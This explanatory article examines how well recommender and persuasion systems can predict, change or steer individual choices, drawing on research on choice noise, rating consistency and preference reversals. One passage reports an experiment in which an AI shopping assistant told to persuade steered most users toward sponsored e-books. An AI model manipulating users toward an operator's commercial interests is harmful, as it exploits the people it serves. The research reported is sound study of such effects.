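# How predictable individual choices are to recommender and persuasion systems

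## What does it mean to predict a person's choice?

A recommender system is software that ranks items for a user by predicting what that user will choose, watch or buy. A persuasion system is software that produces messages or conversation meant to change what a person believes or does. *Pride, Prejudice, and Predictions about People* (Raicu, 2021) describes a belief common among AI researchers that, with enough data and good enough modelling, an algorithm will predict the behaviour of individual people. Psychologists, statisticians and computer scientists have gathered a good deal of evidence on whether this is true, but they do not all mean the same thing by "predict". A result that is sound in one sense of the word can therefore look like support for a much stronger claim in another.

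### What the systems do and what data they have

Netflix uses a recommender system to suggest films and series. The system estimates how likely a member is to enjoy each title. Netflix says the estimate draws on the member's viewing history and ratings, the tastes of similar members, facts about the title such as genre and actors, the time of day, the device, preferred languages and how long the member watched earlier titles. It does not use age or gender. The system then decides which rows appear on the home page, which titles fill them and in what order. Social media feeds can work in much the same way. PPC Land reported that the code X published in January 2026 ranks posts by the predicted probability that a user will engage with them. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)*, defines recommender systems more broadly, as any automated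 systems that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information, including search results.

Netflix has a long record of viewers' behaviour, but only on its own service. The record does not include why someone chose a title or who else was watching.

In earlier work on persuasion by computer, B. J. Fogg defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change attitudes, beliefs or behaviours. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) adopts this definition, under which a system can be persuasive in purpose even if it has no effect on anyone. An everyday example is a shopping assistant whose operator has told it to promote certain products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) built one that helped people choose an e-book while nudging them towards sponsored titles.

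Such an assistant learns most directly from what the customer types, which may include things a viewing log does not contain, such as a budget or who the gift is for. Commercial assistants can also use data from outside the current conversation. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* describes an assistant that remembers a customer's conversations across the company's website, app and household devices. OpenAI uses the current chat to choose the advertisements it shows in ChatGPT and, if the user leaves personalisation on, may also use signals from elsewhere in the account.

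### A group's share, a person's probability, a single outcome

A streaming service could forecast that 70% of its members will like a new film, that one member, Ana, has an 85% chance of liking it, or that Ana will watch it this Friday and like it. All three could be called predicting what people want, but they need very different evidence.

Research on decision making often tries to predict what share of a group will choose each option. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) describes the standard set-up. A model takes in a pair of options, such as two gambles, and gives the probability that people drawn from some population will choose each. Researchers then score the model on pairs it was not trained on. Such a model can predict these shares very accurately without having any information about a particular person.

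The share of a group that makes a choice is the average of its members' individual probabilities of making it, as *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) explains for the risk of reoffending. Different sets of individual probabilities can have the same average. If 70% of viewers like a film, each viewer may have had a 70% chance of liking it, or 70% may have been certain to like it and the rest certain not to. Showing the film to each person only once isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

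Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, asks how to find the chance that one person, a man called Sam, will die within the next year. An insurer would use the death rate among people who match Sam in age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise. The answer depends on which characteristics the insurer matches. Adding more of them does not obviously help, because the group shrinks until it contains only Sam. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

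Dawid's other example is closer to the film example. Karl is about to take a statistics exam. His chance of failing could be the rate at which he fails other exams or the rate at which other students fail this one. Both are defensible, but they usually differ, and neither uses everything there is to know. Similarly, Ana's chance of liking the film could be the rate at which she likes films or the rate at which other people like this one.

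*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that there is a difficulty here, citing Alan Hájek's view that a probability always depends on how the event is described. Dawid finds individual risk more troubling philosophically but arrives at a similar working rule, that a probability for one person is relative to a stated body of information. "Ana has an 85% chance" is shorthand for "85%, given what the service has on record". Raicu's literary example illustrates this. Elizabeth Bennet does not foresee Mr Darcy's first proposal because she has little information about him, and some of it comes from people with reason to dislike him. A better-informed friend might have given the proposal a much higher probability, even if both women reasoned well.

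A single outcome is even harder to predict. Dawid discusses a card game in which the player loses on a diamond and wins on any other suit. The chance of winning is 75%, and nobody who knows the deck could give a better estimate. But each deal is either won or lost, so someone who bets on a win every time will be wrong on a quarter of the deals. Chance also partly determines some events in people's lives. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reports an effort by 147 researchers to forecast who would have a child within three years. The outcome was only moderately predictable, and a simulation of reproductive biology indicated that chance in conception and pregnancy alone limits how well anyone could predict it. Choices also involve chance, since the same person may answer the same question differently on another day. The part of a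 choice that varies in this way is its noise.

### The score of a guess that ignores the person

Suppose 1,000 people watch a film and 700 like it. A predictor that guesses "likes it" for every viewer is 70% accurate without using any information about individuals. A predictor that gives yes-or-no answers must get more than 700 right to show that it uses such information. One that is 72% accurate makes 280 errors, 20 fewer than guessing "likes it" for everyone.

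The item mean is the average answer people give to a question or item. With "likes it" coded as 1 and "does not" as 0, the item mean here is 0.7. A person's deviation is their answer minus the item mean, so it is +0.3 for someone who likes the film and −0.7 for someone who does not. Predicting individuals means predicting these deviations. The item-mean baseline is the score of a predictor that predicts the item mean for everyone, or the more common answer if the answer must be yes or no.

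The baseline, which is the accuracy of making the same guess for everyone, depends on the item. If 95% of viewers like a film, guessing that everyone likes it is right 95% of the time. If a film splits the audience evenly, that guess is right half the time. An accuracy of 80% would be poor for the first film and impressive for the second, so an accuracy figure without its baseline is little evidence of whether a system can tell people apart.

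Published results can look quite different when compared with a baseline. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined language models that stand in for particular survey participants. One model, given a long record of each participant's earlier answers, scored 75.80 on a scale where 100 is exact agreement. Predicting that each participant would give the average of the other participants' answers scored 76.91. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an accuracy of 0.748 for simulated individuals built from rich personal data, compared with 0.746 for simulations built from demographic facts alone and 0.629 for random guessing.

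### Accuracy, correlation, variance and calibration

A second predictor might use viewing history to sort the same 1,000 people into two halves, giving each person in one half a 95% chance of liking the film and each person in the other a 45% chance. If those percentages match the outcomes exactly, 475 people in the first half like the film and 225 in the second.

| Measure | Same forecast for everyone (70%) | Forecast from viewing history (95% or 45%) |
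|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Correlation with the answers | none, as the forecast never varies | 0.55 |
| Share of variance explained | 0% | 30% |
| Calibrated? | yes | yes |

Accuracy is the share of answers the predictor gets right. The history-based predictor answers "likes it" for the first half and "does not" for the second, and is right 475 + 275 = 750 times.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It can be misleading when the data cover many items. Because some films please nearly everyone and others almost no one, a predictor that uses only each film's average rating will correlate well with viewers' ratings across a whole catalogue. Ahn and colleagues therefore recommend computing the correlation separately for each item. A related check is to shuffle the predictions for each item among the people who answered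 it and recompute the overall correlation. If the correlation stays as high, it did not depend on matching predictions to the right people.

The share of variance explained measures how much of the spread in people's answers the forecasts account for. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and for the film it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. That is also the average squared error of a forecast of 70% for everyone. The history-based forecasts have an average squared error of 0.1475, which is 0.0625 lower, so they explain about 30% of the variance. In this example the figure equals the square of the correlation, and Ahn and colleagues use a squared correlation between predicted and actual deviations as their main score. That score can slightly overstate accuracy, because predicted deviations that are all too small by the same factor can still correlate perfectly with the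 actual ones. People's own inconsistency limits this measure as well, and the highest score it allows any predictor is called the test-retest ceiling.

The same predictor adds five points of accuracy and explains 30% of the variance, so a reader has to know which measure is in use. Forecasts can even contain real information without improving accuracy. If the two halves had been at 90% and 50%, the best yes-or-no answers would have been right only 70% of the time, the same as always guessing the more common choice, but the forecasts would have explained 19% of the variance. A predictor therefore has to be compared with the baseline on the measure that suits the claim.

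Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance happen. A good forecaster must be calibrated, but this is a weak requirement. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) gives the example of someone who announces a 60% chance of a home win before every match, whichever teams are playing. If home sides do win 60% of matches, the forecasts are calibrated but nearly useless. Dawid imagines a place where wet and dry days alternate. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated there, and so is one who says 0% or 100% and is always right.

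Dawid makes the test stricter by checking the forecasts within every subset of cases that the forecaster could pick out using their own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. The forecaster who always says 50% then fails. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass this stricter test, their probabilities must converge in the long run. In principle, this gives "the probability that Ana will like it" a definite meaning without claiming that the probability is a property of Ana herself.

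### Predicting, changing and reliably steering

None of these scores measures how useful a forecast is. *Limits to prediction* (Salganik and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes the quality of a prediction, which is how well it matches events, from its value, which is how much it improves some outcome. It also distinguishes predicting in order to adapt from predicting in order to intervene. A hurricane forecast is an example of the first, since it lets people leave in time but doesn't change the hurricane's path.

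Three claims about a system should be kept separate: that it can predict a person's choice, that it can change a choice, and that it can reliably steer a named person. Reliable steering means bringing that person, with high probability, to an outcome chosen in advance.

A system can correctly predict a person's choice without influencing it. Someone who has watched five episodes of a series this week opens Netflix, finds the sixth at the top of the page and plays it. The prediction was correct, but the viewer would very probably have searched for the episode if it had not been there. In that case, the recommendation had almost no incremental effect, which is the difference between what a person does with an intervention and what the same person would have done without it.

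A large change in what people choose may still fall well short of reliable steering. In the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better than the rest on average. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chat assistant that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a statistically significant rise. When the researchers instructed the assistant to persuade, the figure reached 61.2%. That is a very large effect by the standards of advertising, but nearly four in ten people still chose something else. The target was also broad, since any sponsored book counted as a success. Salvi and colleagues measured how far a persuasive assistant moves the average of a group of shoppers, which is much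 weaker evidence that it could get a particular shopper to choose a particular book.

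## Do people make the same choice twice?

Suppose someone faces the same choice on two days and picks A the first time and B the second. A predictor with the same information on both days must make the same guess twice, so it will be right once and wrong once. A better model of the question cannot remove this error. The more often people switch like this, the lower the maximum accuracy any predictor can reach.

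Researchers measure this inconsistency by asking people the same question again. They have to choose the interval with care. If it is short, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. If it is long, their tastes may really have changed. (Another approach works from the entropy, or irregularity, of a long sequence of choices and needs no repeated questions.)

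### Sixty gambles, a week or more apart

In *Limits on Predictability of Risky Choice Behavior* (2020), the cognitive scientists Sifar and Srivastava ran two experiments using 60 problems from a tournament in which research teams competed to predict people's choices. Each problem was a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with a similar average payoff. One offered 8.00 for certain or a gamble that paid 17.10 with a probability of 10% and 6.90 otherwise. Participants answered 30 problems a week for three weeks. Half of the first week's problems were repeated in the second week and the other half in the third, mixed with new ones. In one experiment, 58 people read the payoffs and probabilities on the screen. In the other, 47 people had to learn about the options by trying them out.

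Even someone who answered by tossing a coin would repeat half of their choices, so the raw share of repeated choices is hard to interpret. Sifar and Srivastava therefore used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each person took the gamble. A kappa of 1 means the person repeated every choice, and a kappa of 0 means they repeated choices only as often as expected by chance. For someone who gambles half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so a kappa of 0.25 means repeating 62.5% of choices.

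People who read descriptions of the gambles had a median kappa of only 0.25. Sifar and Srivastava also compared the share of people who took each gamble the first time with the share who took it on the repeat. Across problems, these shares had a correlation of 0.67 to 0.78. They later published a revised analysis with somewhat higher figures in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models* (2022).

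| Agreement between first and repeated choices | 2020 analysis | 2022 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions: individuals (kappa) | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Descriptions: group shares (correlation) | 0.67 to 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Experience: individuals (kappa) | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Experience: group shares (correlation) | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Experience, nearly the same samples: individuals (kappa) | 0.73 to 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.78 |

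The higher group correlations in the 2022 analysis can be explained by its larger groups, so they aren't evidence that people were steadier. The 2020 analysis treated the second and third weeks separately, so each share came from about 15 people. The 2022 analysis pooled them, which gave about 29 people per share, and individual inconsistencies cancel out better in a larger group. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in statistics, doubling the group turns a correlation of r into 2r/(1 + r). Applied to 0.725, the midpoint of the earlier range, the formula gives 0.84, almost exactly the later figure. With 290 people per problem, the correlation would be about 0.98 if the group's tastes did not drift, even though each individual would be as inconsistent as before. A model can therefore predict a group's choices very well even when its members often contradict themselves.

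Some of the inconsistency probably comes from inattention. In one problem, the gamble paid either 22.90 or 9.60 and the safe option paid 9.20, so the gamble always paid more. Still, 16% of people took the safe option the first time, and 11% did when the problem was repeated.

### When noise is a difference in circumstances

The people who learned from experience saw two buttons, and each click showed one possible payoff. They could click as often as they liked before making the one choice that counted, and typically clicked about a dozen times. So the same problem could look quite different on two occasions. If a gamble has a 5% chance of a bad outcome, someone who samples it ten times has about a 60% chance of never seeing that outcome. Someone who sees the bad outcome one week but not the other has a good reason to choose differently.

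When Sifar and Srivastava looked only at cases in which a person had seen almost the same difference in average payoff both times, kappa rose from 0.32–0.40 to 0.73–0.78. For someone who gambles half the time, that means repeating nearly nine in ten choices instead of about two thirds. Much of the apparent noise therefore came from differences in the samples people saw, which a record of the gamble alone would leave out. How random a choice looks depends on what the observer has recorded, as with the individual risks that Dawid discusses.

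The size of the rise is less certain. Nobody assigned people to see matching samples, so the matched cases may include more problems in which one button looked clearly better, and people repeat easy choices more often. But the direction of the result makes sense, and it limits what a retest can establish. As Sifar and Srivastava note, their benchmarks apply only to models that work from the description of the problem. A model that also used the order of the problems, or a large win earlier in the session, might predict better. Similarly, if a streaming service doesn't know who else is watching, choices that depend on those people will look random in its data.

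### Can a model agree with people better than they agree with themselves?

In 2020, Sifar and Srivastava found it odd that cumulative prospect theory, a standard model of risky choice, matched people's choices in the original tournament better than participants in their own experiment matched their own earlier choices. The model's kappas were 0.43 and 0.51, while the participants' kappa was only 0.25.

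Their explanation was overfitting, where a model learns accidents of one dataset that will not recur in another. Tournaments encourage overfitting because teams keep the changes that raise their score, so information about the test data can leak into the models even if nobody trains on those data. Sifar and Srivastava, in *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning* (2021), extended the argument to medicine. Radiologists who look for pneumonia in chest X-rays agree at a kappa of about 0.4, yet researchers have published models with accuracies above 90%.

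If a model predicts people's choices more accurately than people repeat them, that doesn't prove the model is overfitting. Suppose someone choosing between A and B picks A with probability 0.8 every time, regardless of what they picked before. They pick A twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and B twice with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they make the same choice twice 68% of the time. A model that always predicts A is right 80% of the time.

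In general, if the person picks A with probability p, then:

- agreement with their own earlier choice is p² + (1 − p)²
- the accuracy of the best fixed guess is max(p, 1 − p), the larger of the two probabilities.

When p is at least 0.5, the second exceeds the first by (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is never negative.

| Probability of picking A | Agreement with own earlier choice | Accuracy of always guessing A |
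|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 68% | 80% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The earlier choice is a worse predictor because it is itself noisy. One time in five it is B, even though the next choice will probably be A. A predictor that knows the odds always guesses A. The same arithmetic applies to the X-rays. If each doctor has an 80% chance of reading an image as pneumonia, two doctors will agree about it 68% of the time, but a model that answers "pneumonia" will agree with 80% of doctors.

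Kappa behaves the same way. Suppose a person has an 80% chance of choosing the gamble in half the problems and an 80% chance of choosing the safe amount in the other half. Their kappa with themselves is 0.36, and the best predictor's kappa with them is 0.60, the square root of 0.36. By the same rule, a predictor could reach 0.50 if the person's kappa with themselves were 0.25. The model's kappas of 0.43 and 0.51 were therefore possible but still suspiciously high, because the model had information only about the gamble, not the person. It could have reached such values only if nearly everyone leaned the same way on each problem.

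In their 2022 analysis, Sifar and Srivastava found that the parameter values published for the tournament models did not reproduce the original results. When they fitted the models again, the kappas for agreement between the models and the tournament choices were 0.22 and 0.23, below the 0.32 for agreement between people's own repeated choices. The paper's abstract still describes the models as more consistent with people's choices than people are, but its figures support this only for group shares.

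The individual results are more useful for judging how well a system could predict one person. When Sifar and Srivastava fitted the models to one session and tested them on the other, kappa was between 0.08 and 0.14. One earlier answer from the same person predicted much better, with a kappa of 0.32. They also compared 16 models of risky choice published over three centuries. The oldest, which predicts that people choose the option with the higher average payoff, came close to the retest benchmark in predicting the share of a group that chose each option, but it predicted individual choices little better than chance.

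### When self-agreement is a true ceiling

Self-agreement is a true ceiling on accuracy if every choice is either fixed or a coin toss, because self-agreement and the accuracy of the best guess are then equal (100% for fixed choices and 50% for coin tosses). It also applies to a predictor that imitates a person's variability. If a person picks A 80% of the time and a simulation does the same, the simulation will match the person's actual choice only 68% of the time. That would be a fair target for a simulation meant to reproduce someone's behavior, including their inconsistencies, but not for a system that only has to make the best guess.

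In other cases the best possible predictor would be right more often than people agree with themselves, but asking people twice is not enough to show how much more often. Suppose people repeat 66% of their choices. If 32% of the choices are fixed and the rest are coin tosses, no predictor can be right more than 66% of the time. If every choice instead has odds of about 78 to 22, the best predictor is right 78% of the time. Researchers would have to ask the same people many more times to tell these cases apart. Repeated answers can also make choices look more predictable than they are, because people who remember their earlier answers will repeat them more often than their preferences alone would lead them to.

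Hill, Stead and colleagues (1995), in *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use*, built a film recommendation service that worked by email. People's first and second ratings of the same films had a correlation of 0.83. According to Bellogín, Said and de Vries in *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (2014), Hill and colleagues took the square root of this correlation, 0.91, rather than the correlation itself, as the limit on how well predictions could correlate with ratings. This assumes that each rating is the sum of a stable part and some noise. If the stable part accounts for 83% of the variance, two noisy ratings will correlate at 0.83. A perfect predictor would match the stable part exactly and have no noise of its own, so it would correlate with either rating at √0.83.

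This rule explains most of the remaining puzzle about gambles. The retest correlation was 0.85, so the limit is its square root, 0.92. The winning models in the tournament reached 0.92 and 0.94, and a later model reached 0.95 in a different kind of experiment, where people made each choice repeatedly and saw the results. These scores are at or slightly above the limit, and a small excess means little when the figures come from different groups of people.

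Sifar and Srivastava do have other evidence of overfitting. When they fitted the winning type of model to their participants' first answers, its predictions had a correlation of 0.93 with those same answers. When they fitted it to one session and tested it on the other, the correlation fell to between 0.84 and 0.87. Overfitting would account for some of this fall, but each single-session share came from half as many people, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect model.

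They also show mathematically that if two sessions correlate at 0.85 and a model correlates at 0.98 with one of them, its correlation with the other cannot exceed 0.94. The argument is correct, and it means that an extremely close fit to one session cannot carry over to another day. However, the same inequality allows a model to correlate at up to 0.96 with both sessions, so it does not make 0.85 a ceiling.

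### The "magic barrier" in film ratings

Film ratings are numbers on a scale, so researchers usually score a predictor by the size of its errors. One such measure is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (2012) defines the magic barrier as the lowest error anyone can expect from any recommendation algorithm.

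Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive the barrier, the lowest error a predictor can reach, by treating each rating as the person's average rating for that film plus noise. The best prediction is that average, and the remaining error is the noise. If Ana's ratings of a film would average 3.8 stars with a standard deviation of 0.6, the best prediction is 3.8 and its RMSE is 0.6. Any model that seems to do better has probably fitted the noise.

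Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009), in *I Like It... I Like It Not*, asked people to rate the same films more than once. The RMSE between a person's own ratings ranged from about 0.56 to 0.82 stars, depending on which ratings the researchers compared. Both ratings contain noise, so this RMSE is larger than the barrier, which is the lowest error a recommender could achieve when predicting a single rating. If the noise in the two ratings is independent and equally large, the RMSE between them is √2 times the barrier, which puts the barrier between about 0.39 and 0.58 stars.

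Published methods don't always estimate the barrier correctly from repeated ratings. Said and Bellogín describe a study on Moviepilot, a commercial film site, in which 306 users gave 6,299 new ratings to films they had already rated. Bellogín and colleagues' formula for these data uses the raw difference between the two ratings, which makes the barrier √2 times too high. The 2018 procedure measures how far each rating lies from the average of the two and divides by the number of ratings, which makes the barrier √2 times too low when there are only two ratings. If someone rates a film 7 and then 8, the first formula gives a noise level of 1, the second gives 0.5, and the standard correction for small samples gives 0.71.

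The barrier also differs between people. Bellogín and colleagues sorted Moviepilot users by how much their ratings varied within categories such as genre. On a scale of 0 to 100, a simple recommender had an RMSE of 20.1 for the steadier half and 26.3 for the other half. This difference could come from how widely people spread their ratings, rather than how predictable their tastes are. The overall spread of a person's ratings, ignoring genre, was almost as good a sign of how inconsistent they were. If someone gives nearly every film a 70, a system can easily predict their ratings without learning anything about what they like.

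In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had 67 people rate five trailers five times each, with other trailers in between to make earlier ratings harder to remember. Only 122 of the 335 sets of ratings (36%), one for each person and trailer, contained the same rating all five times.

Jasberg and Sizov put the barrier at about 0.73 stars, but they calculated it only from the 213 sets in which the ratings varied. Counting the constant sets as having no noise would lower it to about 0.58. Correcting for the small number of repetitions would then raise it to about 0.65.

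Noise also makes good systems hard to rank. Jasberg and Sizov scored three artificial recommenders against each of the five rounds of ratings. One was the best possible predictor, which used each person's average rating for each trailer, but it did not come first in every round.

They then applied their results to the Netflix Prize, a public competition to predict film ratings. Assuming that Netflix users were as inconsistent as their participants, they estimated a barrier of 0.67 stars. The winning entry had an RMSE of 0.86, so by this estimate its error could still have fallen by about 20%. The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from 67 people rating trailers to 2.8 million ratings of films. If Netflix users were less consistent, perhaps because they had seen some of the films years earlier, the winning entry was closer to the limit than the estimate suggests.

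## How much of a choice belongs to the person and how much to the situation?

A person's choices vary because of the situation as well as noise. Each week, Ana may watch comedies with her flatmates and documentaries when she is alone. A system with data on who was in the room could predict these choices well, while one with data only on how often she watches comedies would often be wrong. Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about how much of behaviour comes from lasting features of the person and how much from the situation. A large part of behaviour also comes from how a particular person reacts to a particular situation.

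### The case for stable tastes

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), the economists Stigler and Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as constant over time and similar across people. If two people behave differently, or one person's behavior changes, economists should, in their view, look for the explanation in prices and incomes.

They used "prices" in a very broad sense that includes a person's time, knowledge and skill. Someone who listens to a lot of classical music becomes better at appreciating it, so each hour of listening gives them more enjoyment and they may listen more. On this account, they need less time to get the same appreciation from music, but their tastes have not changed. Advertising works similarly, by changing what buyers believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product will do for them.

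Stigler and Becker treated fixed tastes as a working hypothesis, which economists should keep if it gives more useful explanations than the alternative. Even under this hypothesis, two people with identical tastes could choose different concerts for decades because their musical experience differs. A recommender system could predict those choices without anyone knowing whether the difference came from taste, experience or income.

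### Single occasions and long averages

Psychologists asked whether someone who is friendlier than most people in one situation is also friendlier than most in another. In 1968 Walter Mischel published a critique of how well personality traits predict behaviour, which started the person-situation debate, according to *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, a recent account of the field. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) reports that studies going back to the 1920s had found that consistency across situations was typically low, though not zero. By 1995 psychologists widely accepted that finding but still disagreed about what it meant.

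Seymour Epstein's reply was that single occasions are a poor test. As *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* recounts, he showed for several kinds of behaviour that measurements become more reliable as researchers average over more occasions. The general form of the Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If any two single occasions correlate at r, two averages of k occasions each will correlate at:

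k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose an observer rates a group of people for friendliness on twenty occasions, and the ratings from any two occasions correlate at 0.3. If the observer averages each person's ratings over ten of the occasions, and separately over the other ten, the two averages will correlate at 10 × 0.3 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 3 / 3.7, or about 0.81.

On each occasion, 30% of the variance recurs and 70% does not. Averaging ten occasions leaves the recurring part at 0.30 but cuts the rest from 0.70 to 0.07. The recurring part then makes up 0.30 / 0.37 of the total, or 81%.

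This doesn't make a single occasion much easier to predict, because the new occasion still has all of its own variation.

| Occasions in the average | Correlation with another average of the same length | Correlation with one new occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Even an average taken over an endless record of someone's behaviour would correlate with their next act at only 0.55, explaining 30% of the variance. So Epstein was right that people differ reliably on average, and Mischel was right that such averages only weakly predict what someone will do in a given situation. Mischel and Shoda compare this to climate and weather. Long-run averages can predict that San Francisco will generally be cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but forecasting a particular day takes more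 than those averages.

The 0.55 limit applies only to a predictor based solely on the person's average. The other 70% of the variance could be noise, but it could also include reactions that the person repeats whenever a particular situation recurs.

### If-then patterns

Mischel and Shoda argued that such reactions are a lasting part of personality, which they described as if-then patterns. For example, one child becomes aggressive if an adult scolds them but not if a peer teases them. Another child might do the reverse, and the two could have the same average level of aggression.

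Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each. The observers recorded how each child behaved in five situations: when another child teased or threatened them, when another child approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised them, warned them or gave them a time out.

The researchers compared each child's behaviour with the average for all the children in the same situation, which removed the situation's shared effect. They then divided each child's encounters into two sets and checked whether the child's pattern across the five situations was the same in both. If a child's variation across situations were only noise, the two patterns would not correlate on average.

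One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. This child's two patterns correlated at 0.89. Another child was most aggressive in response to friendly approaches, and that child's patterns correlated at 0.49. Across all the children, the average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk, so the patterns were only partly stable. Since each pattern summarises many hours of observation, the lower figures imply that a child's pattern would add little to a forecast of a single reaction.

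If-then patterns may also explain why people feel more consistent than the research suggests. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed a study in which observers had recorded the conscientiousness of 63 college students in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistent behaved no more consistently across situations than those who considered themselves inconsistent. But their if-then patterns were much more stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with almost zero for the others.

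Studies of broader traits have also found large differences in how individuals react to particular situations. *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* describes research in which Dutch and Italian students reported their levels of five major traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, in many situations. General differences between people, general differences between situations, and individual reactions to particular situations each accounted for about 12% of the variance. In a later study of Dutch students, which added reports from peers, the shares were about 20%, 12% and 20%, respectively. In both studies, people's average levels of a trait explained about as much of the variance as their individual reactions did, even though psychologists usually regard these traits as general.

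### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Another possibility is that people often have no settled preference until they have to express one. The classic evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), whose first experiment involved 173 male students.

1. The students saw pairs of imaginary bets with nearly equal average payoffs. Each pair had a safer bet, with a high chance of a modest win, and a long shot, with a lower chance of a large win. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the bets were worth $3.95 and $3.94.
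2. For each pair, the students chose the bet they would rather play and rated how strongly they preferred it.
3. They did other work for about an hour.
4. They then saw the bets one at a time. They had to imagine owning a ticket to play each bet and name the lowest price at which they would sell it.
5. The researchers compared the prices with the choices. Someone who would rather play the safer bet should also ask a higher price for it.

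The students chose the safer bet 51% of the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. When they had chosen the safer bet, they put a higher price on the long shot in 83% of cases, and 127 of the 173 students did so every time. When they had chosen the long shot, they put a higher price on the safer bet in only 6% of cases. Their preferences were just as strong when they reversed as when their answers agreed, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

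Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether noise could explain the reversals. They assumed that people have one true preference, which they follow in both tasks apart from occasional mistakes, but this model could not fit the results. If p is the probability that someone truly prefers the safer bet, p × (1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, and it can never exceed 0.25. At p = 0.5, the closest possible case, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all the responses.

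Their explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. On average, the students' selling prices were $3.56 above the average payoff for the long shots and 7 cents below it for the safer bets. People choosing between two bets don't have this starting point. In a second experiment, with different bets, people named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept to sell it. The overpricing disappeared and the predicted reversals became less common, though they still occurred.

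The third experiment used real money and only 14 men, who made each choice and set each price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven of them still reversed their preferences at least some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic's follow-up, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, reported the same effect in Las Vegas.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also released the transcript of an interview with a student who had chosen the safer bet over the long shot all three times. He had priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Lichtenstein showed him that she could sell him the long shot, swap it for the safer bet and buy that back, leaving him 149 points poorer each time. He admitted that his answers were inconsistent, but he still preferred to play the safer bet and thought 399 points was too little for the long shot.

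This student contradicted himself across the two tasks but was very predictable within each. He chose one bet every time and always put the higher price on the other. Preferences that people construct on the spot can therefore be easy to predict if people construct them the same way each time and the predictor knows which task they face.

### Is there a general taste for risk?

Willingness to take risks is a good test of how far a preference extends beyond one task, because researchers have measured it in many ways. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people in long-running survey panels. Some measures use people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, some use their reports of how often they do risky things, and others use their choices between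 options with uncertain payoffs. The table shows the estimated reliability of each kind of measure, which is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Average correlation between measures of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Frequency | Number of alcoholic drinks in the past week | 0.60 | 0.21 |
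| Choice task | Choosing between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The low reliability of choice tasks fits Sifar and Srivastava's finding that people agreed poorly with their own earlier choices when they faced the same gambles again. Bagaïni and colleagues suggest that such tasks need many trials to measure a person's tendency, whereas people who rate themselves can draw on many remembered episodes. If so, self-ratings are more stable partly because people have already done the averaging that Epstein recommended.

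Reliability also varied greatly between activities. Among the frequency measures, it was 0.91 for smoking but only 0.18 for risks in ethical matters. Smoking may be stable because of addiction rather than a stable taste for risk.

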